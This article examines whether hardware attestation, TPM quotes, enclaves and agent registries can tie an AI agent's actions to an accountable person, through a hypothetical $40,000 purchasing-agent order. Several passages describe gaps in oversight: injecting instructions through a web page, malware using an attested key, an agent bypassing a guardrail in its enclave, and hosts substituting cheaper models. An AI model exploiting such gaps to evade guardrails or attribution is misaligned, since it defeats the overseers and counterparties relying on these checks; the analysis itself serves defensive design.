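# Can hardware attestation make a specific person accountable for what an AI agent does?

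## How hardware attestation works, and what accountability would require

Hardware attestation lets someone check a computer they cannot inspect. A chip in the machine signs a statement about the device, or about the software loaded on it, using a key that stays inside the hardware. A remote party checks the signature before deciding whether to deal with the machine. The Trusted Computing Group is the industry consortium that specifies the most common attestation chip. Its *TCG Attestation Framework* (2025) describes the aim as establishing that a device is authentic, has a known configuration and runs known software without unauthorised modifications. Network operators use attestation on routers, and cloud customers use it before sending confidential data to someone else's server.

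An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose actions and carry them out, for instance by sending messages or buying goods. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes agents carrying out real transactions between companies, mostly without continuous human supervision. When an agent does damage, somebody has to work out who should be held accountable. Attestation is an obvious tool for this, because most of the other evidence is records that the agent's own software wrote.

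Suppose Dana buys supplies for her employer. She runs a purchasing agent on her work laptop, and the agent calls an AI model on a cloud company's servers whenever it has to make a decision. The agent places a $40,000 order that nobody at her company wanted, and the supplier sends an invoice. The order could be the responsibility of Dana, who started the agent; her employer, which owns the laptop and the purchasing account; the developer who wrote the agent; or an intruder, if there was one.

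### A quote from a TPM

Attestation uses standard cryptographic tools, including hashes, digital signatures and certificates. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or message, computed so that any change to the input changes the fingerprint and nobody can feasibly find another input with the same one. A digital signature is a value computed from a message and a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate is a signed statement about who or what holds a particular public key. A measurement is a hash of software or data that a machine records so that later changes can be detected.

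Dana's laptop probably contains a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, which holds keys and records measurements. It may be a separate chip or code that runs on the main processor in a protected mode. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), every TPM carries a secret seed from which it derives an endorsement key, and the chance of two TPMs sharing one should be insignificant. The manufacturer can issue a certificate confirming that the key is in a genuine TPM.

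The TPM creates a separate attestation key to sign quotes, the signed messages that report measurements. If it signed them with the endorsement key, which is unique, anyone who collected the signatures could link them and trace what the machine had done. A certificate authority can confirm that both keys are in the same chip. It encrypts a challenge to the endorsement key so that the TPM will release the answer only if the attestation key is also loaded. If the authority receives the right answer, it certifies the attestation key.

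That certificate can show that the key belongs to a genuine TPM without identifying which one. The designers deliberately made this anonymity possible, which fits poorly with accountability, but it is optional. *RFC 9683*, a guide to attesting routers and other network equipment by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, requires the manufacturer to put the device's serial number in the certificates, since routers raise few privacy concerns. A scheme for tracing agents would presumably do the same, but the certificate would still identify only a machine, not the person responsible for the agent.

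The attestation key can sign only data that the TPM has itself hashed. Every message the TPM generates about its own state begins with a special marker, and this key cannot sign outside data that begins with the same marker. Software on the laptop therefore cannot get the TPM to sign a fake quote.

A quote reports the contents of platform configuration registers, or PCRs. Each PCR holds one hash, and software cannot simply write a value of its choice into it. It can only extend the register, an operation that the documentation of tpm2-software (2020), an open-source toolkit for TPMs, describes as joining the incoming value to the existing one and hashing the pair:

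new = H(old || measurement)

H is the hash function and || means "joined end to end". Suppose a register starts at 0, and the laptop loads a boot loader with hash *a* and then an operating system kernel with hash *b*. The register becomes H(0 || *a*) and then H(H(0 || *a*) || *b*). Loading the two in the opposite order, or loading another program between them, gives a different final value. Malware that loads later cannot restore the register to an approved value, because it would have to find a measurement that produces that value, which means breaking the hash function.

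The measurements build up as the machine starts. A small piece of trusted start-up code measures the next piece of firmware, extends the result into a PCR and only then hands over control. The firmware does the same for the boot loader, and the boot loader for the kernel. The machine also keeps an event log that lists each measurement and what was measured. Nobody needs to sign the log, because anyone can replay it through the formula and check whether it produces the register values in the quote.

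Suppose the supplier wants to know what Dana's laptop is running before accepting an order. Its checking service sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and specifies which registers to report. The TPM puts the register values and the nonce into one structure and signs it with the attestation key. The laptop sends back this signed structure, called a quote, with the key's certificate and the event log. Fedorkow and colleagues list the conditions the reply must meet. The signature must be valid under a certificate that leads back to the manufacturer. The nonce must match the one the service sent, or the quote may be an old one. The log must reproduce the signed register values, and the entries that matter must match reference values, which are the hashes of software that somebody has approved in advance. The reply must also arrive soon enough to count as fresh.

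A quote that passes all of these checks is solid evidence about how the laptop started up, but much weaker evidence about what happened at three in the afternoon. Fedorkow and colleagues don't cover continuous checking of a running system's memory, which they treat as a harder and still open problem. A Linux component can measure each program as it launches, which would record the file containing Dana's agent. But an intruder who took over the agent after launch, without starting any new program, could leave the registers unchanged.

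A TPM relies on other software to supply its measurements. Nothing measures the first piece of measuring code, so the verifier has to trust it. The consortium's specification defines "trust" only as an expectation of behaviour, giving the example that we expect a thief to behave like a thief. A platform may enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately.

### A report from an enclave

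To approve a TPM quote, a verifier has to approve a long list of software, from the firmware upwards. Enclaves shorten the list. An enclave is an area of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer. According to *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026), a study of enclave software, a user must still trust only the processor, its firmware and the code inside the enclave. The user doesn't have to trust the surrounding operating system, which may be hostile. Intel's SGX technology isolates a single process, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a virtual machine.

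On an AMD server, attestation works roughly as *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes. The platform loads the virtual machine's image, and a security processor inside the chip hashes it to produce the launch measurement before the machine starts. Later, a program inside the virtual machine requests a report and supplies up to 64 bytes of data of its choice. The security processor returns a signed report containing the launch measurement and that data. Intel's TDX has a data field of the same size. It also has four registers that software can extend while the virtual machine runs, which *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) compares to the PCRs of a TPM.

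The signature on an attestation report can be traced to the chip's vendor. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes how AMD's root certificate signs an intermediate certificate, which signs a certificate for the individual chip's key, and that key signs the report. The chip derives the key from its own secret and its firmware versions, so the certificate shows whether the firmware is out of date. According to slides from AMD, the report includes a chip identifier that links it to the right certificate. Intel's chain is less direct. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), one Intel-supplied enclave holds the attestation key, and another Intel enclave signs a certificate for that key, under a chain that ends at Intel.

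Those 64 bytes are the most important part of the report for accountability, because they are where the program can include data about a particular action. The hardware signs whatever the program supplies. A verifier often has the program insert a nonce. *SoK* (2022), a survey of enclave designs, mentions inserting a public key certificate so that the other side can open a secure channel to only that enclave. A program could also insert the hash of a purchase order. To interpret the bytes, a reader of the report has to know what the measured program does with the field.

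*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for an AI agent. The researchers took an open-source guardrail, a filter that screens an agent's inputs and outputs, and ran it in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. It ran inside a wrapper program that handled every message. For each reply, the wrapper put a hash of the request and the reply into the data field. Anyone with the public code and the two messages could recompute the hashes. In tests of tampering, changing a line of the guardrail produced the wrong measurement in all 10 attempts. Altering a byte of the attestation broke the signature in all 100 attempts, and altering the reply broke the match in all 100.

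The binding works, but it covers only part of the system. The developer's own agent, which the developer wanted to keep private, loaded after the measurement and was not included in it. The language model ran elsewhere, behind an outside company's interface. Because the certificate chain ended at Amazon, users had to trust the cloud company to measure the code correctly. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the result as proof of safety.

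A TPM quote can accommodate the same technique. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) examines action records, which are signed log entries in which an agent's software notes what it did, on whose authority and with what result. The signature shows that the software held a key, but not what the software was, so a system with a swapped model or a disabled filter can keep producing records that look flawless. Sokolov therefore hashed the recorded outcome together with the verifier's nonce and put the hash into the quote. When Sokolov substituted a different outcome, the check failed. The trial used a software emulation of a TPM, so it demonstrates the protocol but does not test the strength of real hardware.

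A matching measurement identifies the binary, but people audit source code. To connect the two, an outsider has to compile the source and get exactly the same measurement. Of the 115 enclave deployments Wilde and colleagues examined, only 27 had published both source code and a reference to compare against. The researchers reproduced ten of those, three of them only with non-public information from the developers. For the other 91 percent of the 115, an outsider can at best confirm that the enclave runs the developer's official build, and has to take the developer's word for what the build does.

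### Who checks, and on whose behalf

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, has a common vocabulary for attestation, set out in *RFC 9334* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The attester is the machine that produces evidence. The verifier appraises the evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. The verifier relies on an endorser, typically the manufacturer, to vouch for the hardware, and on a reference value provider to supply the approved hashes. In Dana's case, the laptop is the attester and the supplier is the relying party. The verifier could be a service that the supplier hires or one that Dana's employer runs.

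One organisation may fill several roles, and if the employer runs both the laptop and the verifier, the supplier still has to take the employer's word. The route the evidence takes also matters. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the laptop gets a result from the verifier and shows it to the supplier. In the background-check model, the laptop gives its evidence to the supplier, who forwards it to a verifier. Only the background-check model gives the supplier the raw quote by default, and a supplier who expects to argue about an invoice a year later would want a copy.

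RFC 9334 defines roles for the owner of the verifier and the owner of the relying party, because each sets a policy, but it defines none for the person who operates the attester. The architecture exists to help one system decide whether to deal with another, so it doesn't need that role. A scheme for holding Dana accountable therefore has to get Dana's identity from another source.

### What there is to attest

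The agent that ordered the goods consists of several parts in several places. The model weights are the numbers that training produced. A surrounding program sends text to the model and acts on its answers, and a prompt describes the model's job. Tools let the agent take actions, and credentials such as passwords and access keys let it use accounts. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the whole system.

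| Part | In Dana's case | What a quote from the laptop could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | On the cloud company's servers | Nothing; the servers would need an attestation of their own |
| Surrounding program | On the laptop | The program file, if the operating system measures what it launches |
| Prompt | Dana's instructions, plus whatever the agent reads on the job | Only text that some measured program hashes and records |
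| Tools | A browser and the supplier's ordering site | The software on the laptop's side |
| Credentials | A login to the company's purchasing account | Perhaps that a key sits in the TPM, but not who caused its use |
| Operator | Dana or her employer, depending on whom one asks | Nothing |

Whoever controls the server can measure the model itself, but this takes extra engineering, and a laptop's TPM doesn't help. The prompt may be the most troublesome part. An intruder can give the agent instructions through a web page it reads, without touching the laptop's software. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at the level where prompts, tool access and credentials can change while the model stays the same.

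They also raise two problems that measurement cannot solve. A model can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that establishes what an agent is cannot guarantee how it will behave. Agents are also easy to copy. One configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances, and credentials do not reliably distinguish them. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6 percent of organisations ran their agents on shared access keys, and only 21.9 percent treated an agent as having its own identity.

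### Three senses of accountability

People who say that somebody should be "accountable" for an agent can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement about attestation comes from switching between these meanings.

Accountability requires three things. The first is being able to name someone. A register that lists Dana as the holder of laptop 4471 makes this possible before anything has gone wrong. The second is attribution, which means establishing whose act the order was. The third is liability, which is a legal duty to pay for the goods or make good the loss.

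Each can hold without the others. The register may name Dana even though an intruder placed the order from another country. Investigators may establish this without ever learning who the intruder was. Her employer may have to pay although no one there wanted the goods, because the supplier had good reason to rely on an order from the company's account. An agent cannot be held accountable in a person's place, because the law does not treat it as a person. Any standing it has comes from its principal, the human or organisation it acts for.

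A signed quote is most directly relevant to part of attribution. It can help show which machine produced an order and what state that machine was in. Naming a person requires a record that links machines to people, which no chip creates, and liability requires a rule that assigns it.

### The chain from a chip to a person who answers

To get from the quote to somebody who pays the $40,000, the supplier would have to settle six questions, in roughly this order.

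1. **Is the attestation genuine?** The quote must come from a real chip whose key nobody has extracted. Researchers have published attacks that defeat some of these protections, so a valid signature does not close the matter.
2. **What software and what model ran?** The measurements must match something that a person has examined. In Dana's case this takes evidence from two places, the laptop and the cloud.
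3. **Did that machine produce this action?** A genuine quote from a healthy laptop proves nothing about an order that came from a different one. Something has to tie the order to the quote, such as a hash in the data field, and the quote has to come from the machine that the supplier thinks it is talking to.
4. **Who controlled it?** Dana may have typed the instruction. A colleague may have used her unlocked laptop, or an intruder may have reached the agent through a web page. The registers could read the same in every case.
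5. **Did authority pass through each delegation?** Dana's employer authorised Dana, up to some limit. Dana authorised the agent, which may have handed the job to another agent. A break or an overreach at any link could mean that nobody with the power to spend $40,000 ever agreed to it.
6. **Does the law attach a consequence?** Even with every fact agreed, some rule has to say whether the order binds the employer and whether anyone can recover the money from Dana or the developer.

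The first three questions are mainly about machines, and attestation was built to answer questions of that kind. The fourth requires evidence that links the machine to a person. A supplier who has only an attestation quote knows a good deal about a laptop, but not who is responsible for the agent. The boldest proposals would establish that link in advance by registering every chip that can run an agent to a person who agrees to answer for it.

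## The case for tying every agent to a chip and a human

Anyone can create a thousand email addresses or access keys in an afternoon for almost nothing. If an agent's identity is only an account, an operator with a bad record can simply open another. A chip is harder to replace because somebody has to buy it, and a person is harder still. Proponents argue that tying each agent to both would prevent its operator from escaping responsibility for what the agent did.

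Two documents from 2026 make most of this case. Drake's *Agent Identity Registry System* (2026) proposes a worldwide registry that would tie each agent's identity to a security chip where possible. Drake runs 1id.com, an identity service for AI agents, and submitted the plan to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months. The other document, *The Human Root of Trust* (2026), is an unsigned paper whose central requirement is that every agent be traceable to a human.

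### A registry on the model of domain names

For internet domain names, ICANN sets policy, Verisign keeps the master list for .com, and competing registrars sell names to the public. Drake copies this division of labour for AI agents. A governance authority would set policy, accredit the other bodies and keep the list of chip manufacturers whose certificates count. A single registry operator would run the master database, including an index of every chip already in use. Competing registrars would check the hardware, enrol agents and issue the tokens that agents show to websites and other services.

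Each agent gets a permanent identifier of 20 random consonants. Using only consonants prevents people from registering identities in bulk to find and sell ones that spell words. Nobody, including the governance authority, can delete an identifier, revoke it or give it to another agent. A supplier who has had trouble with an agent can permanently refuse its identifier and warn other suppliers about it.

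The newest version of the draft, 05 from October 2026, permits only one such registry. In version 03, from May, Drake let anyone with a domain name run a separate one, and the same chip could get an identity in each. A single registry prevents such duplicates but makes everyone dependent on one operator. As a safeguard, Drake would keep encrypted copies of the data in escrow so a successor could take over.

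Despite the talk of chips, an agent can join without one. The registry sorts identities into five trust tiers, according to the evidence behind them:

| Tier | What holds the agent's key | Does each identity need its own physical device? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A TPM with a manufacturer's certificate | Yes |
| Portable | A smart card or USB security key with a manufacturer's attestation | Yes |
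| Enclave | A hardware enclave, such as the one in Apple's computers | No; the owner can often create more keys |
| Virtual | A virtual TPM or a cloud company's key service | No; the cloud company can create more |
| Declared | Ordinary software | No |

Drake distinguishes keys that can't be extracted from a device from keys that are scarce, two properties people tend to confuse. An enclave can protect its keys well, but if its owner can generate new ones for free at any time, a thousand keys do not imply a thousand devices. Only the sovereign and portable tiers therefore count as scarce.

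The tier also doesn't measure how an agent behaves. In version 03, Drake rates an agent with a software key and years of good behaviour as more trustworthy than a new agent with a TPM. An agent can move up to a stronger group of tiers later, but the move permanently disables its old keys, because a software key left active would be an easier way to take over the identity.

### Enrolling a chip

Suppose Dana's employer enrols her laptop in the sovereign tier. As in ordinary TPM certification, the registrar has to confirm that the attestation key, which will sign for the agent from then on, is in the same genuine TPM as the endorsement key. Otherwise somebody could submit a real manufacturer's certificate alongside a key held in ordinary software. In version 05, Drake sets out this exchange:

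1. The registrar takes the manufacturer's certificate for the TPM's endorsement key and checks that it leads back to a manufacturer on the approved list.
2. The registrar encrypts a random secret to the endorsement key and sends it with a nonce. Only the TPM that holds the private half of the key can recover the secret, and it does not reveal the secret to the laptop's software.
3. The TPM replies with a nonce of its own. Both sides compute the same session key from the secret and the two nonces.
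4. The registrar sends a command for the TPM to generate its endorsement key again from a standard template. The TPM's seed gives the same result every time, and it has to match the key in the certificate.
5. The registrar sends another command, to create the attestation key from a fixed template.
6. The TPM attaches to each response a hash that it computes with the session key. The registrar computes the hash too, and a match shows that the response came from inside the certified TPM.
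7. The registrar hashes the endorsement key's public half to get a fingerprint of the chip. If the registry already lists that fingerprint under another identity, the enrolment fails.

Generating the endorsement key again helps prevent one chip from obtaining several identities, which could happen if registrars accepted any endorsement key, because a TPM commonly carries certificates for several. Version 03 accepted either of two types of key, but version 05 accepts only one type, and each TPM has exactly one key of that type. The procedure is simpler for a USB security key because the manufacturer's attestation includes a serial number, and the fingerprint comes from that number.

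Once a chip backs an identity, it can never back another, even if its owner retires the first. An operator whose agent has a bad reputation therefore cannot wipe a laptop and enrol it under a new identity. An identity can have several chips, such as a laptop's TPM and a security key.

Permanent enrolment also causes problems for honest users. If an identity's only enrolled chip breaks, nobody can regain control of that identity. Drake deliberately omits a recovery procedure, because an attacker could use it by pretending to have lost a device. Somebody who buys a second-hand laptop cannot use its TPM for a top-tier identity if the previous owner enrolled it. A chip that a registrar enrols by mistake also stays reserved.

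Once enrolled, the agent uses its key every time it acts. It signs a fresh challenge from the registrar and receives an access token, which Drake suggests should last about five minutes. The token identifies the agent's public key, and the agent must also prove to the supplier that it controls the matching private key. It can do this by signing the web address, the token and a hash of the contents for each request. Somebody who copies the token from a log file therefore can't use it without the hardware key. If Dana's supplier had required all this, the $40,000 order would have arrived with a signature over its text from the key in her laptop's TPM, which is much more than a login to a purchasing account provides.

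### What 10,000 identities would cost

Security researchers use the term Sybil attack for one person posing as many. Hardware is supposed to make such attacks expensive. Drake (2026), in *Hardware Attestation for Email Sender Verification*, a companion draft about mail from automated senders, puts the price of a hardware-backed identity at roughly $20 to $2,000, against approximately nothing for one that exists only in software. If each identity needs its own device at price *p*, then *N* identities cost

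cost = N × p

At $20 to $2,000 each, 10,000 identities would cost $200,000 to $20 million. Assuming a USB security key retails for about $50, a key for each identity would cost $500,000 in total.

Half a million dollars would put off most spammers, but the total matters less than how many messages each key can send before recipients notice the abuse. A $50 key adds a twentieth of a cent to each message if it sends 100,000 before anyone blocks it, but 50 cents if mail servers block it after 100, which makes bulk spam unprofitable. The permanent link helps because a blocked key cannot return under another name, but someone still has to detect the abuse and share the result. Drake accepts this, and describes resistance to Sybil attacks as a means to building reputations.

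The cost of acquiring many identities also depends on whether issuers share one registry of devices. The email draft lets one device enrol with several independent issuers. With 20 issuers, an attacker needs only 500 keys for 10,000 identities, which cost $25,000 at $50 each, although a receiver who compares hardware fingerprints could spot the duplicates. Version 05 removes this saving by using a single registry, but a dishonest registrar could still invent fingerprints and label software keys as hardware. Corrupting one registrar might then be the cheapest way to get 10,000 identities. Drake concedes that the central index cannot detect invented fingerprints or limit the damage they cause, and relies on accreditation and audits instead.

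Honest companies would face the same prices. A company with 10,000 agents in a data centre has far fewer than 10,000 TPMs, and a server's TPM normally supports only one sovereign identity. The company could buy a security key for each agent or settle for the virtual tier. It could also run all the agents under one identity, since Drake intends an identity for an independently accountable actor, not for every running copy of a program. That would be a sensible way to save money, but the registry couldn't show which of the 10,000 copies placed an order.

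None of this does much to solve Dana's problem. Her supplier is arguing about one $40,000 order, and a fraudster who can get $40,000 out of one identity will pay $50 for it. Hardware cost helps deter cheap misconduct on a large scale, but when a single act does the damage, the supplier needs the name of the person responsible.

### The human at the end of the chain

A name, or at least a person, is what *The Human Root of Trust* sets out to provide. It describes three ways in which accountability fails. Sometimes no human answers for the agent at all. Sometimes a username or an access key stands in for a human, but a thief can take it or several people can share it. And sometimes everyone knows who authorised the system, but there is no trail of what the agent then did. The paper's answer has three parts, which it calls pillars:

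- **Proof of humanity.** Before an agent can act, its principal passes a biometric check that establishes a single, unique human being. Companies do not qualify.
- **Hardware-rooted device identity.** A chip in the person's device holds a key that never leaves it, and signs to show that the authorisation came from that device.
- **Agent action attestation.** A layer of software checks each action against what the person authorised before the agent carries it out, and signs a record afterwards.

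Suppose all three had been in place when Dana's agent placed its order. Dana proves that she is a real person and, from her own laptop, authorises the agent to spend up to $5,000 on supplies. When the agent tries to spend $40,000, the checking layer blocks the order. If the layer fails, or if Dana really did approve $40,000, the supplier has a signed receipt that can be traced to Dana. It lists the action, its time, the authorisation behind it and the key that signed it. *The Human Root of Trust* expects such receipts to be used in audits, by regulators and in court proceedings.

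This is the strongest version of the case. It covers the machine, the person and the act together, and it can stop a bad order as well as trace one to a person afterwards. The moral argument for it is that people should not be able to act on the world through machines while nobody answers for the result. The paper argues that accountability is much harder to add once a system is in general use, citing the web's thirty years without a proper identity layer.

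*The Human Root of Trust* does not specify a protocol, though. It gives no format for the receipt, no procedure for a supplier to verify one, and no rule about who runs the checking layer or keeps its records. It calls itself a starting point, and leaves the protocol to cryptographers and the fit with existing regulation to lawyers. Until someone does that work, the claim that a receipt would stand up in legal proceedings is only a hope.

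The paper also describes two ways to build the system, which differ more than it acknowledges. On the "hardware-native path", the fingerprint or face reader in a phone or laptop checks the person, and a chip in the same device holds the key. But the first pillar requires proof that the person is unique in the world, and the paper does not explain how a reader in one laptop could provide this. Borrowed devices are a separate problem. On the "open path", a global biometric service confirms that the principal is a unique human without revealing which one, and ordinary software manages the device's keys.

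So an agent on the open path may have no chip behind it, and its receipt may lead to a person nobody can name. *The Human Root of Trust* maintains that the receipt is the same either way, but it isn't for Dana's supplier. Proof that a real person approved the order is better than nothing, yet the supplier can't invoice that person without a name. Someone would need the power to uncover it, and the paper doesn't give anyone that power.

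Excluding companies is also awkward. Dana's employer has the $40,000, but a chain that must end at one human would end at Dana, who may not be the person who should pay.

### Where the human drops out of the registry

Drake's registry is much closer to something an engineer could build, but versions 03 and 05 both state that human operators are "accommodated but not required". In version 03, an agent's record had an optional field for the responsible operator's email address. Drake explained that future laws might require some agents to have a responsible person and let others operate alone, and that the email address would link an agent to that person where the law required it.

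In version 05, Drake goes further in the same direction by forbidding the registry to keep operators' contact details in an agent's record. A registrar may collect them, by choice or because the law requires it, but must keep them separate. The change is meant to protect privacy, since a permanent identifier for an agent can reveal a good deal about the person behind it. But the supplier could then look up the agent that sent the $40,000 order, find a genuine, permanent, TPM-backed identity, and learn nothing about Dana or her employer.

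In a separate Internet-Draft, *Problem Statement for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, Beyer (2026) instead treats the missing link between an agent and the human who authorised it as the problem to solve. Beyer argues that existing systems authenticate software but have no model for connecting it to a person. Much the same criticism would apply to a registry of chips with no field for the operator.

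The registry is also limited in what it can establish about the machine. In version 03, Drake puts physical attacks on the chip and malicious software on the host computer outside the scope of the design. Drake acknowledges in version 05 that malicious software on the legitimate machine may be able to use the protected key and act as the agent. Drake maintains that the system still "preserves attribution", which is true only in the sense that the signature leads to the right registry entry. If an intruder placed the order through Dana's laptop, the registry would still attribute it to the laptop's agent. Enrolment also does not establish which model or software the agent runs. Drake leaves that to measured boot and other attestation, as separate layers.

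Drake had to narrow a similar claim in the companion email draft. In March 2026, Drake wrote that a receiving server could verify that a message "was composed on" a device with a genuine security component. The April version claims only that the sender has access to such a component, and Drake adds that the attestation proves "hardware presence, not message composition locale". A chip's signature shows that whoever sent the message could get that chip to sign it, but not where the message was written.

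Drake replies that a registry should do one job. "This registry is a birth certificate office, not a police department," Drake writes in version 03. It records that an agent exists and which hardware it is tied to. Other services determine whether the agent is trustworthy, what it may do and who operates it, and they attach their findings to its permanent identifier. The domain name system works this way, and it grew to hundreds of millions of names partly because it never policed what people did with them. A registry that also monitored behaviour would collect far too much information about everyone who used it.

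This argument is sound as engineering. Suppose Dana's employer obtains a signed credential from its bank, stating that an identifier belongs to the company and may commit it to up to $5,000 per order. The supplier could demand such a credential before accepting any order, and Drake explicitly allows credentials about operators. The hardware key would make the credential more useful, because nobody could copy the key to another machine.

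But the bank supplies the name in that arrangement. The credential is only as reliable as the bank's checks on its customer, and it would name the same company if the agent's key were in ordinary software. The comparison with a birth certificate is also inexact, because a birth certificate normally names the parents. Domain registrars normally collect their customers' contact details, whereas Drake leaves that to each registrar and to local law. The draft lets other services attach a responsible human but defines none of those services, so anyone who wants to use the registry for accountability has to identify the accountable person separately.

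### How far deployment has got

Very little of this exists outside Drake's own companies. In May 2026, version 03 listed a little over 20 enrolled test identities at 1id.com, on hardware that included Intel firmware TPMs, YubiKeys and an Apple enclave, and 309 accounts at MailPal, an email service for AI agents that accepts 1id.com identities. Version 05 omits figures on the grounds that they change faster than the specification. Drake operates 1id.com, which version 05 lists as a beta release, as well as MailPal and a chat platform for agents, which it lists as alphas.

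The governance authority does not exist yet, so an interim operator runs the registry. The registry's software can create and check agent records, but other operations in the specification return an error. The seven-step TPM enrolment is still a proof of concept that Drake has tried on four TPMs, and the working registrar uses an older procedure. The draft is an individual submission with no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force. *The Human Root of Trust* lists no implementation and invites readers to build the first one.

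## The case for attestation as evidence about software and model

Other researchers would use the chip only to establish what a machine was running when an agent acted, and would rely on other records for names, permissions and liability.

### A record and a quote, checked together

Sokolov designed the scheme for hashing action records into TPM quotes with this division of labour in mind, and compares an action record to the logbook an aircraft's crew writes and a quote to the sealed flight recorder. The logbook covers what the crew did and who approved it. The recorder is valuable because the crew didn't build it and doesn't control who opens it.

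An investigator needs both the record and the quote, because even a flawless quote doesn't show that anybody authorised the action. Sokolov's verifier therefore assesses the action and the platform separately. It uses the record and the operator's rules to class the action as Authorised, Unauthorised or, if the record is incomplete or ambiguous, Indeterminate. It uses the quote to class the platform as Attested if the measurements match the approved values, Contested if they don't, and Expired if the quote is stale or a key or certificate behind it has lapsed.

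Sokolov is most interested in the combination of Authorised and Contested, where the paperwork looks in order but the machine was not running what the operator claimed. Dana's case could easily be the reverse. If her employer had set a limit of $5,000, the $40,000 order would be Unauthorised and Attested, because a laptop running the software it was supposed to run had placed an order that nobody had approved. The supplier would at least know to stop looking for a tampered operating system and ask who, or what, had instructed the agent.

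Sokolov tried four cases:

| What Sokolov did | Result |
|---|---|
| Sent a fresh nonce to a machine in the approved state | Attested |
| Put a different model measurement into the register | Contested |
| Answered a new nonce with the quote from the first case | Expired |
| Presented a forged outcome with the quote from the first case | Rejected before any verdict |

All four came out as intended, but the experiment was small. Sokolov used an emulated TPM and, for the "model measurement", loaded a made-up value into a register without hashing any model. The verifier didn't check a manufacturer's certificates. Because Sokolov wrote the test record to be properly authorised, the experiment covered only three of the nine possible pairs of verdicts.

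In practice, somebody has to request the quote at the right time. A TPM's boot registers reset when the machine restarts, so a quote requested during a dispute six months later describes the laptop as it is then. To have evidence about the order, the supplier's system must send a nonce when the order arrives and keep the reply. Sokolov would accept timestamps instead of a nonce, but either way the parties have to set up the system before anything goes wrong.

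### What a proof of a guardrail establishes

Jin and colleagues' Proof-of-Guardrail system detected all simulated tampering, and they also measured the overhead of producing such evidence. They ran the system in an AWS Nitro Enclave, an isolated virtual machine on Amazon's servers, with an open-source agent called OpenClaw. They put the agent on the chat service Telegram, where users could ask it for an attestation during a conversation.

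Jin and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 34 percent from running in the enclave, with individual steps 25 to 38 percent slower. They attribute it to encryption and to the network proxies that an enclave needs. Producing an attestation took about 100 milliseconds and checking it took 5, which hardly matters when the agent needs two or three seconds to write a reply. The hourly server cost rose much more, from $0.0104 for an ordinary agent to $0.192, because an enclave has to hold the whole guardrail in memory, including its own Linux kernel. That is 18.5 times as much, but still only about $140 a month, which a company that lets an agent place $40,000 orders can afford.

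Attestation proves to users that the guardrail ran, but how much that protects them depends on how well the guardrail works. For content safety, the researchers used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. It caught 54 percent of the unsafe content in the test conversations, and 59 percent of what it flagged was unsafe. Nearly half of the unsafe messages therefore got past the filter, and each could still have carried a valid attestation that the filter ran.

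This is one reason Jin and colleagues refuse to call the result "proof of safety". Another is that users can check the guardrail only if its code is public, which lets a dishonest developer study it for ways around it. They give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof and still misleads its readers. The developer's private agent also runs in the same enclave as the guardrail and may be able to bypass it if the agent can execute commands there. The researchers therefore suggest that developers keep only prompts and other text that cannot run as code private.

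The attestation covers the wrapper program that asked for a safety rating, but not Llama Guard 3, the model that gave it. The model ran outside the enclave, and the wrapper called it over the internet through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host models. Jin and colleagues point out that the wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine service, and they leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust that service.

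### Getting a model into the quote

That decision is harder than it sounds, because a model's name is only text in a request. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on identifying models from one-word answers to trivial questions, cites an audit by Gao and colleagues of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights. A host can save money by running a smaller model, or a quantised one, which stores each weight less precisely, and customers have so far been unlikely to notice.

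Attestation could settle which model a customer is getting if the host cooperated. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) proposes that hosts run models in enclaves so customers can check. In a test with a small Llama model and one request at a time, the enclave added about 9 percent to the wait for the first word. Customers would have to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of relying on the host's honesty.

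An ordinary attestation doesn't mention a model at all, however. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write its basic form as

σ = Sign(Hash(Code), nonce)

where the key that makes the signature σ stays in the hardware. Weights are data that the code loads later, so the formula leaves them out, along with the prompt and everything the model reads. To cover them, the measured code has to hash them itself and put the result where the hardware will sign it. A server built for this purpose could compute

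d = H(weights, prompt, tools, settings, request, reply, nonce)

and place *d* in the report's data field. The quote would then tie the reply to everything in the brackets, provided that the code really used the items it hashed. Duddu and He design attestations for a setting where several parties give private data to one model and each wants to check what happened to its own. They use enclaves because the purely cryptographic ways of running a large model on private data can take hundreds of seconds per token, a token being a word or part of one.

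The weights are the easiest item to measure because they are stored in fixed files, and a quantised copy has a different hash. But if a company keeps its model secret, customers must trust the company about which model the hash identifies, as with any secret program.

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes that enclaves examine the secret material on the customer's behalf. One enclave compiles the source code and signs a report that links the source's hash to the measurement of the compiled program. A second enclave runs an agreed set of audits on the same source and signs a report that links the source's hash to the results. The customer checks that both reports refer to the same source and that the running program has the measurement in the first report. Nobody outside the company sees the code. Both enclaves must run public software, or the customer would be trusting a different secret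 program.

Imamura built the auditing half on Intel SGX and used it to run a standard security scanner on Python code. The method would also work on model weights, which have no source code, by auditing them directly. A company could still run twenty audits and show customers only the one it passed, so Imamura advises customers to specify in advance which audits they require.

Prompts are harder to attest than weights. A developer's standing instructions rarely change, so measured code can hash them once. The rest of what the model reads, such as web pages and tool outputs, changes with every step, so it must be recorded anew each time.

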